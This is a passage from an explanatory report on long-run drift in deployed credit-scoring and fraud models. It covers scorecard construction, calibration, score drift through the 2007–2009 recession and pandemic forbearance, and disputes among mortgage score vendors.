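# Long-run drift in deployed credit and fraud models, and what it implies for continuously updated AI systems

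## How credit and fraud scores are built, used and checked

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a loan. The model turns facts about the borrower into a score, which the lender uses to decide whether to lend and at what price. Card issuers score payments in a similar way to find those a thief may have made. Lenders have used such models for live decisions since the late 1950s, longer than almost anyone has used any other kind of system that learns from data. Over that time, the economy and borrowers' habits have kept changing. These changes cause drift, which is a change in the data a deployed model receives or in how its inputs relate to outcomes. Developers of language models and other learned systems now face a version of this problem, since they alter those systems while people are using them, and they have only a few years of experience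 to draw on.

### From old loans to a score

To build a score, a lender starts with past loans whose outcomes it already knows. For each loan, it needs two snapshots of the borrower. The first contains what the lender could have known at application, such as income, existing debts and past late payments. The second, taken after an outcome window, records whether the borrower defaulted. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes a design for credit-bureau scores in which the snapshots are 18 to 24 months apart. Banks commonly define default as being 90 days or more behind on a payment, but definitions differ, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the examiners' manual from the FDIC, a US bank regulator.

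If the outcome window lasts 24 months, the newest loan the model can learn from is already two years old, so a scorecard reflects a slightly out-of-date population when it is first used. Those loans also went only to applicants whom some lender had accepted, so everyone else's outcomes are missing.

Next the modeller cuts each input into ranges, or bins, and compares how repayers and defaulters spread across them. The usual summary is the weight of evidence:

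weight of evidence of a bin = ln(share of all repayers who fall in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in it)

A positive value marks a bin that is safer than average. Logistic regression, the standard method, then finds the weights that best predict default when all the inputs work together:

ln(odds) = constant + weight₁ × evidence₁ + weight₂ × evidence₂ + …

Odds here means the number of repayers for each defaulter.

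Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, worked through the whole process on Give Me Some Credit, a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. On their partly automated scorecard, a borrower with no payments 30 to 59 days late in the past two years gains 8 points. A borrower with one such payment loses 13 points, and a borrower with two or more loses 28. The weight of evidence for the clean record is 0.532, which alone would be worth about 15 points on the scale they chose. The card gives only 8, most likely because it also counts payments that were 60 or 90 days late, and the same people tend to appear in all these counts. The regression divides the points among overlapping inputs. Overlap is also one reason why a typical model has, by the Federal Reserve's account, only eight to fifteen inputs out of the hundreds that a credit record can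 yield.

### The points scale

Log-odds are awkward to read, so the modeller converts them into points:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

The odds assigned to one score and the number of points that doubles the odds determine both constants, the factor and the offset. *Create a Scorecard with a Logistic Regression Model*, a tutorial from the software company SAS, assigns odds of 30 repayers per defaulter to a score of 600 and doubles the odds every 20 points. Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to their logarithm, so 20 must equal factor × ln 2, as the documentation for the scorecard-building software Toad explains. The factor is therefore 20 ÷ ln 2 = 28.854, and the offset is 600 − 28.854 × ln 30 = 501.86. An applicant with odds of 60 to 1 scores 501.86 + 28.854 × ln 60 = 620.

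| Score | Repayers per defaulter | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 | 11.8% |
| 580 | 15 | 6.3% |
| 600 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 620 | 60 | 1.6% |
| 640 | 120 | 0.8% |

On Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, every 20 points also doubles the odds of repaying. A clean record scores 36 points more than two late payments, so with everything else equal, a borrower with a clean record has odds of repaying 2^(36/20), or about 3.5, times as high as a borrower with two late payments.

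### Cut-offs

To use a score, a lender picks a cut-off and refuses credit to anyone who scores below it. The FDIC describes the choice as a balance between approving more people and losing more money. Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $100 and a default costs it $3,000. The lender breaks even at 30 repayers per defaulter, so its cut-off on the scale above should be 600. If a recession then halves the odds of repayment at every score, applicants at 600 include only 15 repayers per defaulter. The score still puts applicants in the right order, but the lender now loses money, on average, on those who score between 600 and 619. Raising the cut-off to 620 stops these losses. The FDIC calls moving the cut-off one of the most common responses to a weakening model, and often the easiest.

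In practice, banks may not rely on a single cut-off. Some send cases with middling scores to a human reviewer, and some set different cut-offs for different groups of customers. Others combine two scores in a grid, typically one from the application form and one from a credit bureau, and study past losses in the squares where the two scores conflict.

### Ranking power and calibration

The recession example shows the difference between ranking power and calibration, which people often confuse. Ranking power is how well a score places riskier cases below safer ones. Calibration is how closely a model's predicted default rate matches the actual rate.

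Three measures of ranking power are common in the literature. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Gini coefficient rescales the AUC as 2 × AUC − 1, so that chance is 0. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, or KS, is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who score below it. Poretschkin and Naeven's partly automated scorecard reached an AUC of 0.852, or a Gini of 0.70, and a second scorecard whose bins they set by hand came within 0.002 of that AUC.

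All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. Adding 20 points to every borrower's score would leave them unchanged but make every predicted default rate wrong by a factor of about two. To check calibration, a lender has to compare predictions with outcomes directly, for instance by plotting the observed odds in each score band against the band's average score, as the SAS tutorial does.

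FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, promises only that its score ranks borrowers by risk. In its illustration, ten borrowers repay for each one who does not at a score of 660, compared with three at 620, but FICO says the odds at any score change with the economy and lenders' practices. This position is convenient for a vendor because a score that only ranks borrowers cannot be wrong about the default rate. The FDIC, a US bank regulator, also treats most scores as rankings, but says that a score must give accurate probabilities as well to be most useful.

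The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. Modellers usually test the finished model on a hold-out, a random part of the sample that they set aside. Poretschkin and Naeven held out 30 percent. An out-of-time test uses cases from a later period, so it can reveal drift that a random hold-out, drawn from the same period as the training data, cannot. Glennon's (2006) workshop slides from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, list the two as separate checks.

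### How card fraud differs

A card-fraud model also produces a score and needs a cut-off, but the card issuer has only seconds to act, while a lender may have days. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a system in which simple blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the issuer authorises the payment. In this system, the statistical model scores the payment just afterwards, so that the issuer can block the card before the next theft. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) instead treats the model as part of the payment path, where each added delay annoys the cardholder.

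Fraud is also very rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model catches 90 percent of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest payments. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 frauds and 999 honest purchases, so only about one alert in twelve is right. According to the Handbook, investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may ignore further ones if too many prove false. AUC can hide the problem. Poretschkin and Naeven warn that even in credit, where defaults are much more common than fraud is in payments, AUC can look high while a model does poorly on the rare class.

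Unlike a recession, which happens regardless of the model a bank uses, thieves change their methods to get past the model. This is called adversarial adaptation. The old methods also remain in use. Bolton and Hand (2002) point out that new criminals keep entering the field, many of them unaware of what detectors already catch, so an issuer has to keep using its earlier tools alongside the latest ones.

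### Kinds of drift

Covariate shift is drift in the mix of cases, while cases with the same inputs still carry the same risk. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of rising wages, which move more applicants into the upper income ranges. Concept drift is a change in the risk of cases with the same inputs. The paper's example is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. Once layoffs begin, for instance, an applicant is more likely to default than one with the same income and payment history was last year.

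The wage example can also involve concept drift. If prices rise along with pay, $4,000 a month buys less than it used to, and the people who now report that income are worse risks than the people who reported it before. Real events often cause both kinds of drift at once.

Forrest and Djurovic (2025), in *Drifts, Shifts and Instabilities in Scorecard Model Risk*, list label shift as a further kind. Here the overall default rate changes, while repayers as a group, and defaulters as a group, look the same as before. By Bayes' rule,

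odds given the inputs = overall odds × (how common the inputs are among repayers ÷ how common they are among defaulters)

If the overall odds halve and the ratio stays the same, everyone's odds halve. On the scale above, everyone's score should fall by 20 points, and the ranking stays the same. Under the definitions used here, this counts as concept drift because the same inputs now carry a different risk, but it is a mild form that a new cut-off can correct. Drift is harder to handle when an input no longer predicts risk as it did, because the ranking is then wrong.

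The size of a shift in the borrower population is a poor guide to how much it harms a scorecard. Forrest and Djurovic constructed an example in which one safe group of borrowers grew from 1,000 to 6,010, and refitting the scorecard barely changed its weights. In a variant, the groups kept roughly their old sizes, but defaults in one small group rose from 5 in 100 to 47 in 142, and the largest input weight fell from 2.25 to 0.23. The population stability index, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved from its baseline, was more than a hundred times higher in the first, harmless case.

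### From store credit to neural networks

Lenders scored loan applicants with points before they had statistics to justify the scores. Kiviat (2019) describes early schemes in which professionals earned more points than labourers, home owners earned more than renters, and anyone whose total passed a threshold got credit. Historians usually date statistical credit scoring to 1941, when the doctoral student David Durand analysed instalment loans from several dozen banks and finance companies for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Poon, who wrote a history of the scorecard business, cautions that nobody knows how much Durand's report influenced later systems.

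According to the Federal Reserve, large retailers and finance companies began using credit scoring in the late 1950s, and most of the largest US banks and card issuers used it by the end of the 1970s. Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* recounts that William Fair and Earl Isaac, who founded the firm now called FICO in 1956, built each model for a single lender's customers, and that a bank's model would not have worked for a department store. Scores that drew only on credit-bureau records, and that any lender could buy, arrived at the end of the 1980s. FICO launched its general score in 1989 and says it became available from all three large US bureaus in 1991. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, recommended bureau scores for mortgages too, and a great many lenders were now using one family of models to make decisions.

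Fraud detection took a different technical route with Falcon, a neural network that monitors card payments in real time. Falcon appeared in 1992, according to FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, and its developer at the time was HNC Software. An early American Banker report, *Canada Trust Co signs pact to use HNC system*, put it on more than 70 million accounts at 24 US issuers. A later report from the same publication, *Card Briefs*, counted 16 of the world's 25 largest issuers among its users. HNC, which sold Falcon, claimed that it cut fraud losses by 20 to 30 percent compared with other techniques.

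### What kinds of record exist

Panels of individual loans are the most open kind of evidence, because outsiders can run their own tests on them, but their weakness is the selection of loans they contain. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, notes that German Credit is probably the most common data set in credit-scoring research. Of its 1,000 cases, 300 are defaults, more than four times the share in Give Me Some Credit. Researchers also use loans from the peer-to-peer company Lending Club. A panel of granted loans cannot show how rejected applicants would have fared, and it comes only from lenders whose data has been released.

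Central banks have broad data and do not sell scores, but they seldom get to study the models that lenders use. The Federal Reserve built its own scoring model for its 2007 report, but it relied on Fair Isaac's figures to show how well FICO scores separate borrowers. In those figures, about 40 percent of new accounts with scores below 520 went bad, compared with less than 1 percent of those with scores of 760 or more.

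Regulators' orders can describe a failure in detail that no company would volunteer. But they cover only faults that somebody noticed and an agency chose to pursue, so they overrepresent dramatic failures. A model that grows less accurate each year may never lead to an order. Bank examiners do not fill this gap either. The FDIC tells its examiners to review how a bank validated its models, because the validation itself is the bank's job.

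Vendors know the most about how deployed models age, and they choose which results to publish. The FDIC notes that some vendors will not show the key formulas even to their client banks. Secrecy has a decent justification in fraud detection, since publishing a method helps fraudsters. But Bolton and Hand observe that it also leads to withheld data and censored findings, which other researchers struggle to assess.

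Failures of private models are seldom published. The Federal Reserve found little public information about lenders' proprietary models of any kind, and a bank that retires a bad scorecard has no reason to publicize it, so nobody outside the banks can count these failures. The published record therefore probably makes scoring models look better overall than they are, because it consists of the models that lasted and a few failures too big to hide.

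## Why old credit scores still rank borrowers while default rates shift

In the last section's example, a recession halved the odds of repayment at every score, which raised the default rate at 600 from 3.2 to 6.25 percent. Because 20 points double the odds on that scale, the lender had to raise its cut-off from 600 to 620 to bring the default rate at the cut-off back to 3.2 percent.

| Score | Default rate before | Default rate after |
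|---|---|---|
| 560 | 11.8% | 21.1% |
| 580 | 6.3% | 11.8% |
| 600 | 3.2% | 6.25% |
| 620 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 640 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Each score now has the default rate that used to belong to the score 20 points below it. If the odds fall by a factor of k, the cut-off has to rise by 20 × log₂(k) points, so a fall to a quarter would require a 40-point rise. The borrowers keep their order. As long as repayers and defaulters each keep the same spread of scores, AUC, Gini and KS do not change, and a lender that watched only those measures would see nothing wrong while its losses roughly doubled.

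### Fixed score bands in the 2007–2009 recession

Demyanyk (2010), in *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score*, looked for this pattern in subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. She grouped loans from 2005, 2006 and 2007 into bands by the borrower's score when the loan began, then measured the share of borrowers in each band who missed more than two payments within a year. In all three years, that share was lower in the higher bands. But it rose in every band from one year to the next, and 2007 borrowers with scores above 700 did as badly as 2005 borrowers with scores between 500 and 600.

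That is a shift of at least 100 points in two years. It probably overstates the shift for mortgages in general, because someone with a score above 700 who still took a subprime loan is likely to have had a weakness the score does not cover, such as a small down payment. Demyanyk also reports a much smaller shift from FICO, which found that mortgages made in 2008 to people with a score of 700 performed like those made in 2006 to people with a score of 670.

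Her third example comes from VantageScore Solutions, a company that the three large US credit bureaus created to sell their own score. In 2003, a lender with a cut-off of 750 could expect 0.8 percent of its loans to default. From 2006 through 2008, the expected rate at that cut-off was 1.6 percent, and the lender would have needed a cut-off of 810 to get back to 0.8 percent. Offsetting a doubling of risk therefore took 60 points on VantageScore's scale, compared with 20 on the scale above, so a shift in points is hard to interpret without knowing how many points double the odds.

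After the recession, FICO and VantageScore gave lenders the same advice. In American Banker's *Borrower Behavior Shifts Impact Credit Score Values*, a FICO director says that borrowers with a score of 720 had been performing worse, on average, than before 2006, and that lenders should raise their cut-offs in a downturn and lower them in an expansion. The FDIC planned to use scores to help define a "subprime consumer loan", and VantageScore's chief executive, Barrett Burns, warned the agency that a fixed score would not represent the same risk from one year to the next.

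The loans studied by Demyanyk, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, show the same pattern, and unlike the two companies, she had no score to sell. But her five bands are wide, so they could hide a lot of reshuffling among borrowers within a band.

### FICO drift

"FICO drift" is the industry's name for a change in the repayment odds at a given FICO score. FICO illustrates it with existing credit card accounts and the FICO 8 version of its score, counting an account as a default if it falls 90 days behind within 12 months. The odds at each score peaked in the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when government payments and lenders' concessions held defaults at historic lows. The odds then fell back towards their earlier level. FICO adds that they still rose steeply with score, so high scorers remained much more likely to repay than low scorers.

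The company attributes such shifts to causes that a credit file does not record. It says that a few years before the pandemic, people wondered whether a decade of growth had inflated scores. In both cases, it advises lenders to check the calibration of their own models. A lender that based its cut-off on the unusually good outcomes of 2020 and 2021 would have set it too low for the years that followed.

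This account depends on the fact that scoring software applies a fixed formula to one person's file. Other people's behaviour affects the score only when the developer fits the formula, which may not happen again for decades. Popular descriptions of credit scores get this wrong. Demyanyk, for example, writes that a score ranks a person against the rest of the population, so that it depends on other people's behaviour as well as the person's own. If that were literally true, the average score could hardly move. But Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*, found that the average US household score, on a scale sold by the credit bureau Equifax, rose from about 712 to about 719 between March and September 2020.

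### A mortgage score more than 20 years old

The longest public test of such a formula comes from US mortgages. The mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have relied on a score called Classic FICO since the late 1990s, according to Glowacki and Huff (2026), in *Analysis of credit bureau data and mortgage fit statistics*. The name covers more than one model, and the versions in use today may have been built after the agencies began relying on FICO. In a July 2025 white paper, FICO gives no exact build dates but calls them "20-plus year old" models, which places them before the middle of 2005. They were nearly eight years old when lenders made the first loans in the public data, in 2013, and at least 20 when lenders made the last, in 2025.

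Some older evidence covers harder years. *Meeting with Representatives of FICO* (Knight, 2011), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, contains company slides comparing FICO 8 with the version before it on mortgages opened between 2005 and 2008. FICO set each version's cut-off so that 86 percent of borrowers passed. Of those who passed, 2.0 percent later fell 90 days behind under either version. Of those who failed, 11.8 percent fell behind under FICO 8 and 12.0 percent under the older version. A third version, tuned to mortgages, separated borrowers better than both, with 1.7 percent falling behind above the cut-off and 13.4 percent below it, so tailoring the score to the product helped more than updating it.

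FICO was trying to persuade regulators to use scores instead of a checklist of past credit problems, and it had no obvious reason to make its older version look good. But it had first removed borrowers with heavy debts or small down payments, which left about 29 percent of the mortgages, so the near tie holds for a fairly safe group. The slides also do not name the older version, so it is unclear whether it is one of the Classic models.

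Two newer scores now compete with Classic FICO. VantageScore 4.0 comes from a company owned by the credit bureaus, and FICO 10T is FICO's own successor. Both use trended data (the "T" in 10T), which records how a borrower's balances have moved over time. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved both in 2022.

The Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, compared the ranking power of VantageScore 4.0 and Classic FICO in December 2024. Two days later, VantageScore's *Missing the Mark* (2024) called on the institute to withdraw the study, partly because FICO was a paying member of the forum that had financed it. Tobias Peter and Sissi Li of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, made their own comparison in 2025 and summarised it in National Mortgage News' *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*. The actuarial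 firm Milliman has tested FICO 10T against VantageScore 4.0 twice for FICO. The first study, by Glowacki and Huff, used credit bureau data. The second, *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana, 2026), became possible when Fannie Mae (2026) and Freddie Mac released FICO 10T scores for their past loans on 1 July 2026.

Several of these analyses report the share of eventual defaulters that a score had placed in the riskiest tenth of borrowers. A score that ranked borrowers at random would place about 10 percent of defaulters there.

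| Analysis | Loans | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Institute, 2024 | Fannie Mae loans, 2013–2023 | Defaulters in riskiest tenth: VantageScore 4.0 30%, Classic FICO 29% | A forum with FICO among its members, according to VantageScore |
| AEI, 2025 | Released agency loans, all scores | Defaulters in riskiest tenth: VantageScore 4.0 32.9%, Classic FICO 32.0% | AEI's article names no funder |
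| FICO, 2025 | Mortgages from April 2016 to April 2017, weighted to resemble agency loans | Defaulters in riskiest tenth: FICO 10T 51%, Classic FICO 43% | FICO |
| Glowacki and Huff, May 2026 | Nearly 20 million mortgage accounts from one bureau | FICO 10T ahead of VantageScore 4.0 on all three measures | FICO |
| Glowacki and colleagues, July 2026 | 46 million agency loans, 2013–2025 | KS over 6% higher for FICO 10T than for VantageScore 4.0 | FICO |

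Neither think tank found a large gap between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. In the Urban Institute's figures, the order reverses further up the scale, where the riskiest half of borrowers includes 80 percent of defaulters under Classic FICO and 79 percent under VantageScore 4.0. AEI found Classic FICO slightly ahead on two of the three measures that VantageScore prefers. But the two scores can differ widely for the same person. Peter and Li write that a borrower with a Classic FICO score of 720 might have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800. Two formulas can sort a large population about equally well while misranking different borrowers.

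### Averaged scores and missing borrowers

VantageScore had claimed a far bigger lead, saying its score identified up to 49 percent more defaults than Classic FICO among loans going into the pandemic. AEI traced much of the difference to two methodological choices.

A mortgage can have several credit scores because each bureau keeps its own file and a loan may have two borrowers. For each borrower, the agencies use the middle of three scores or the lower of two. AEI says VantageScore followed that rule for Classic FICO but averaged the three bureaus' scores for its own model. In Urban Institute figures reprinted in the FICO white paper, averaging raised the share of defaulters that Classic FICO placed in the riskiest tenth from 29 to 31 percent, and the share that VantageScore 4.0 placed there from 30 to 32 percent. That two-point increase is twice the difference between the models. Averaging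 only VantageScore's scores would therefore increase its relative lead from 3 percent (30 against 29) to 10 percent (32 against 29).

The other choice was to keep only loans with a Classic FICO score of 720 or less. This necessarily weakens Classic FICO's measured performance, because it removes most of the variation in scores that could distinguish one borrower from another. In National Mortgage News' *VantageScore 4.0's predictive power stands up to scrutiny*, VantageScore defends the cutoff as a stress test, which ought to concentrate on the borrowers most likely to default. That is a fair reason to study risky borrowers, but selecting them by another sign of risk, such as heavy debts, would have made the comparison less lopsided.

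The public data have the same defect at the other end. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac generally required a Classic FICO score of at least 620, so almost nobody below that level is in the data. FICO estimated the effect on mortgages from 2016 and 2017 by comparing its full sample with one that it had reweighted to resemble the agencies' loans. On a KS scale from 0 to 100, the results were:

| Sample | Classic FICO | FICO 10T | Gap |
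|---|---|---|---|
| All conforming mortgages | 52.0 | 57.0 | 5.0 |
| Weighted to resemble agency loans | 44.3 | 52.7 | 8.3 |

Classic FICO lost 7.7 points and the newer score lost 4.3, though neither formula had changed. VantageScore's reply to AEI says the opposite, that the missing loans only help Classic FICO, but does not explain how. FICO has the better argument about ranking among approved loans. VantageScore has a stronger objection in *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy* (2026), which is that data on approved loans leave out the people its score would newly admit.

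FICO does not always follow its own argument. Its headline result for FICO 10T, an 18.8 percent gain in KS over Classic FICO, comes from the reweighted sample, where by FICO's own reasoning the older score is at a disadvantage. In the full sample the gain is 9.7 percent. The white paper also says that FICO 10T improves on Classic FICO by five times as much as VantageScore 4.0 does. FICO got that ratio by comparing its own 18 percent gain in the riskiest tenth with the Urban Institute's 3.4 percent for VantageScore 4.0. The two figures come from different loans that had different amounts of time to default, and Classic FICO identified 43 percent of defaulters in one sample and 29 percent in the other.

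The July 2026 release was the first to include all three scores for the same loans. According to FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public*, Milliman found that FICO 10T outperformed VantageScore 4.0 in every year of lending, with a KS about 5 percent higher outside the pandemic years and over 8 percent higher on the most recent loans. Anyone can download the data to check these results. VantageScore's *Five Fatal Flaws* (2026) had already criticized the May study for using one credit report per borrower when mortgage lenders use three.

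### Ageing is only part of the gap

A newer score can beat an older one even if the older one has not got worse. FICO 10T uses reported rent payments and trended data, which all three bureaus first offered in 2011. Developers of the Classic models did not have such trended data. FICO credits the gain to new data, new techniques and changes in consumer behaviour, and only the last of these is drift. The 9.7 percent gain in KS therefore combines any ageing of the older score with two decades of improvement, and ageing may account for little of it. None of these analyses measures ageing directly by comparing the same formula's KS on comparable loans from 2005 and 2025.

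The economy during the test period also limits what we can learn from the loans. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* describes 2013 to 2025 as relatively benign, and the one shock, the pandemic, as hard to interpret because relief programmes followed so quickly. FICO's claim that Classic FICO stayed reliable through the 2007–2009 recession may well be correct, but the public loan data cannot confirm it.

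VantageScore says evidence from the pandemic favours its own score. In a May 2026 press release, the company promoted a study by Prosperity Now, which it calls an independent research firm, that found "41% better risk differentiation" for VantageScore 4.0 under stress. The release names no funder, and risk differentiation is not one of the three measures the agencies specified for judging scores. A more useful finding is that VantageScore 4.0 was better at predicting which borrowers would default once their paused payments resumed. If other researchers can replicate that result, the score would have an advantage on the very loans where a clean record had become least informative.

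FICO also points out that the loans had different lengths of time to fall behind. The Urban Institute counted any loan that was ever 90 days behind, so a 2013 loan had ten years or more to reach that point and a 2023 loan had far less. The institute tested both scores on the same loans, so the comparison between them still holds. But its 29 percent figure doesn't measure Classic FICO's performance over a fixed period and isn't comparable with a figure from a 24-month test.

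Lenders have begun to replace Classic FICO, partly for reasons other than its accuracy. Peter and Li point to frustration over FICO's fees, which rose from about $0.60 per score in 2018 to $4.95 in 2025, and to political pressure for competition. In September 2026, regulators opened VantageScore 4.0 to all lenders selling to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). By late November it had over 20 percent of the mortgage securitisation market, according to Rodriguez (2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). As of late September, the two agencies had not yet adopted FICO 10T, which performed best in Milliman's tests (Sinnock, 2026, *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*).

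### Paused payments on a clean record

Everything so far assumes that the entries in a credit file keep their meaning, but in 2020 the meaning of one of the most important entries changed. The CARES Act, the main US pandemic relief law, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages stop paying for up to a year (known as forbearance) and automatically paused federal student loans. Lenders may ordinarily report a loan in forbearance as past due. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020* that the Act required lenders to report paused loans as current, and that some loans already past due seem to have been reported as current too. Scoring formulas still counted each month without a recorded missed payment in the borrower's favor, even if the borrower had paid nothing.

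Scores rose as a result, and they rose more for borrowers who had sought help. *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, reports that mortgage borrowers who took forbearance gained 14 points on average between March 2020 and March 2021, while those who never did gained 7. Borrowers who started below 620 gained 57. Part of that 57-point gain was probably an ordinary rebound, since unusually low scores tend to recover somewhat over time. But by March 2021 more than 70 percent of the borrowers still in forbearance were making no payments, and their payment status did not distinguish them from borrowers who were paying.

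Federal Reserve economists disagreed about how much of the national rise in scores came from forbearance. Goodman and colleagues, at the Board in Washington, attributed most of the sudden fall in the number of people with subprime scores to it. They observed that delinquency among low scorers fell most for mortgages and student loans, the two kinds of debt that the law covered. Kowalik and colleagues, at the Boston Fed, attributed most of the rise in scores to falling card balances. Lockdowns had cut spending and government payments had raised incomes, so people were using less of their card limits. In their data, a drop of 10 percentage points in the share of the limit used was associated with a gain of about 9 points in the score.

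The Boston team then calculated how much forbearance had raised the average credit score. A household that stopped paying its mortgage for a quarter lost 11 to 14 points in 2019, but only about 1 point in 2020 if it was in forbearance. However, fewer than 2 percent of all households were in mortgage forbearance and not paying. If each had lost 13 points, the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points between March and June 2020, instead of 4.4.

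That calculation seems sound for mortgages, but it leaves out student loans. The Boston team excluded them from its analysis of credit variables because the government had paused all the federal ones. Student borrowers entered forbearance automatically, and many had low scores. The Boston calculation also concerns the average, while the Board's economists were asking about people near the bottom of the scale, where a few missed payments matter most. Neither team measured the effect of the student-loan pause separately, so its share of the rise remains uncertain.

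The two teams agree that scores became less informative about people in forbearance, which is what matters most for ranking. Kowalik and colleagues followed households that paid nothing on their mortgage from March to September 2020. Among those with the lowest initial scores, the average change in score was only 4.8 points worse than for similar households that kept paying, and among those with the highest it was 1.5 points worse. A new cut-off can't repair this kind of drift, because two people of different risk end up with nearly the same score. Lenders seem to have been wary, since Goodman and colleagues found that applicants with low scores became less likely to obtain credit early in the pandemic, even as their scores improved.

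### Later card delinquencies

Credit card delinquencies began to rise at the end of 2021. *The Role of Credit Scores*, a 2023 essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, examines whether people whose scores had recently improved accounted for more of the rise than their scores would suggest. It defines this group as adults aged 20 to 64 whose score was below 600 three years earlier and above 600 one year earlier. For 2022, these are people who crossed 600 between 2019 and 2021.

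Before the pandemic, card delinquency in this group followed a similar pattern to that of the whole population. Afterwards the gap widened and stayed wider than in the past. The essay treats this as suggestive evidence that people who gained points during the pandemic were less financially secure than those who gained them in earlier years. After the 2007–2009 recession, by contrast, the share of people moving above 600 rose slowly and the increase lasted, perhaps because better jobs had raised their scores.

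The comparison sets people who recently crossed 600 against everyone, including people with scores of 800. A sharper test would compare them with people who had held the same score for years. If the recent climbers defaulted more often, the score would have misranked the two groups by risk. The essay makes this seem likely but doesn't show it.

The pause also affected the outcomes used to refit models. A loan that the lender reports as current cannot count as 90 days late, even if the borrower has paid nothing. A developer who trained a new score on borrowers from 2020 and 2021 would therefore have used records in which some non-payers appeared as repayers. Retraining on the latest data is the usual remedy for drift, but here that data had the same fault as the old score's inputs.

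### Student loans return to credit files

The pause lasted much longer for federal student loans. Interest began to accrue again in 2023, but the government kept missed payments out of credit reports until the end of September 2024. According to Axios' *Record-breaking share of student loans marked delinquent, report says* (2025), New York Fed economists estimated that about 16 percent of student-loan balances, some $250 billion, were at least 90 days late by the end of that year. They called this a "shadow" delinquency rate because the official figures did not yet include it. The official rate was still below 1 percent then, but it rose to almost 8 percent one quarter later (Fortune, 2025).

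Scores then fell very quickly. The New York Fed had looked at data from before the pandemic to see what a newly reported student-loan delinquency does to a score. Apollo's *Households with higher FICO scores are harder hit* (2025) charts the results, which grow with the score a borrower has to lose:

| Score before the delinquency | Average change |
|---|---|
| Below 620 | −87 points |
| 620–659 | −143 points |
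| 660–719 | −165 points |
| 720–759 | −165 points |
| 760 or higher | −171 points |

In March 2025, the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog estimated that more than nine million student loan borrowers would see their credit scores drop significantly in the first half of the year. CBS News' *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit. Here's why that matters* reports that 2.2 million lost more than 100 points in the first quarter alone. The average loss on FICO's own score seems to have been smaller. College Help Guide's *Student Loans Are Tanking Credit Scores*, a second-hand summary of a FICO report from spring 2026, gives an average loss of 62 points since January 2025. The New York Fed uses Equifax's score, which may explain part of the difference.

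On the scale at the start of this section, where 20 points double the odds of repayment, a 100-point fall would cut those odds to one thirty-second of their former value. Real scales differ, but few of these borrowers can have become that much riskier between December and March. Many had stopped paying months before. A lender that approved one of them for a car loan in late 2024 saw a score that was too high and was corrected only after the approval.

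The pause had hidden existing trouble for only some of the borrowers who later defaulted. In a Liberty Street Economics analysis of borrowers who newly defaulted on student loans in the last quarter of 2025 or the first quarter of 2026, roughly one in four had been behind before the pandemic and had gained a reprieve. The others had been up to date in 2019 or had owed no payment then, so a lender that set aside the paused years and used the last ordinary record would have found no missed student-loan payments for most of them.

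## How far default predictions miss when a model meets later loans

A score that ranks applicants well is enough for a lender that only has to choose among them, but setting interest rates or holding money back for losses also requires accurate predicted default rates.

### Thirteen years of loans, 169 tests

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, measured how wrong default predictions can be, using about 24 million US mortgages made between 2004 and 2016. Kiefer works at the FDIC and Mayock at a university, so neither had a commercial interest in a credit score. They fitted a logistic regression to each year's loans and used it to predict defaults in all thirteen years, which gave 169 pairs of training and test years. The inputs were facts known when the loan began, such as the borrower's credit score, the loan's size relative to the home's value, and whether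 the interest rate was fixed. They counted a loan as a default if, within 24 months, the borrower fell at least 90 days behind, went bankrupt or faced foreclosure. They modeled purchase loans, which pay for a home, separately from refinance loans, which replace an existing mortgage.

For each pair, they calculated

error = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) ÷ actual defaults

The predicted number of defaults is the sum of the loans' predicted probabilities, so it is 50 for 1,000 loans that each have a 5 percent predicted chance of default. If 80 of those borrowers default, the error is −37.5 percent of the actual number. An underprediction cannot go below −100 percent, but an overprediction has no upper limit. Predicting half as many defaults as occur gives an error of −50 percent, while predicting twice as many gives +100 percent.

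This measures calibration, not ranking power. Kiefer and Mayock chose it because they wanted to know whether models predict how many borrowers will default.

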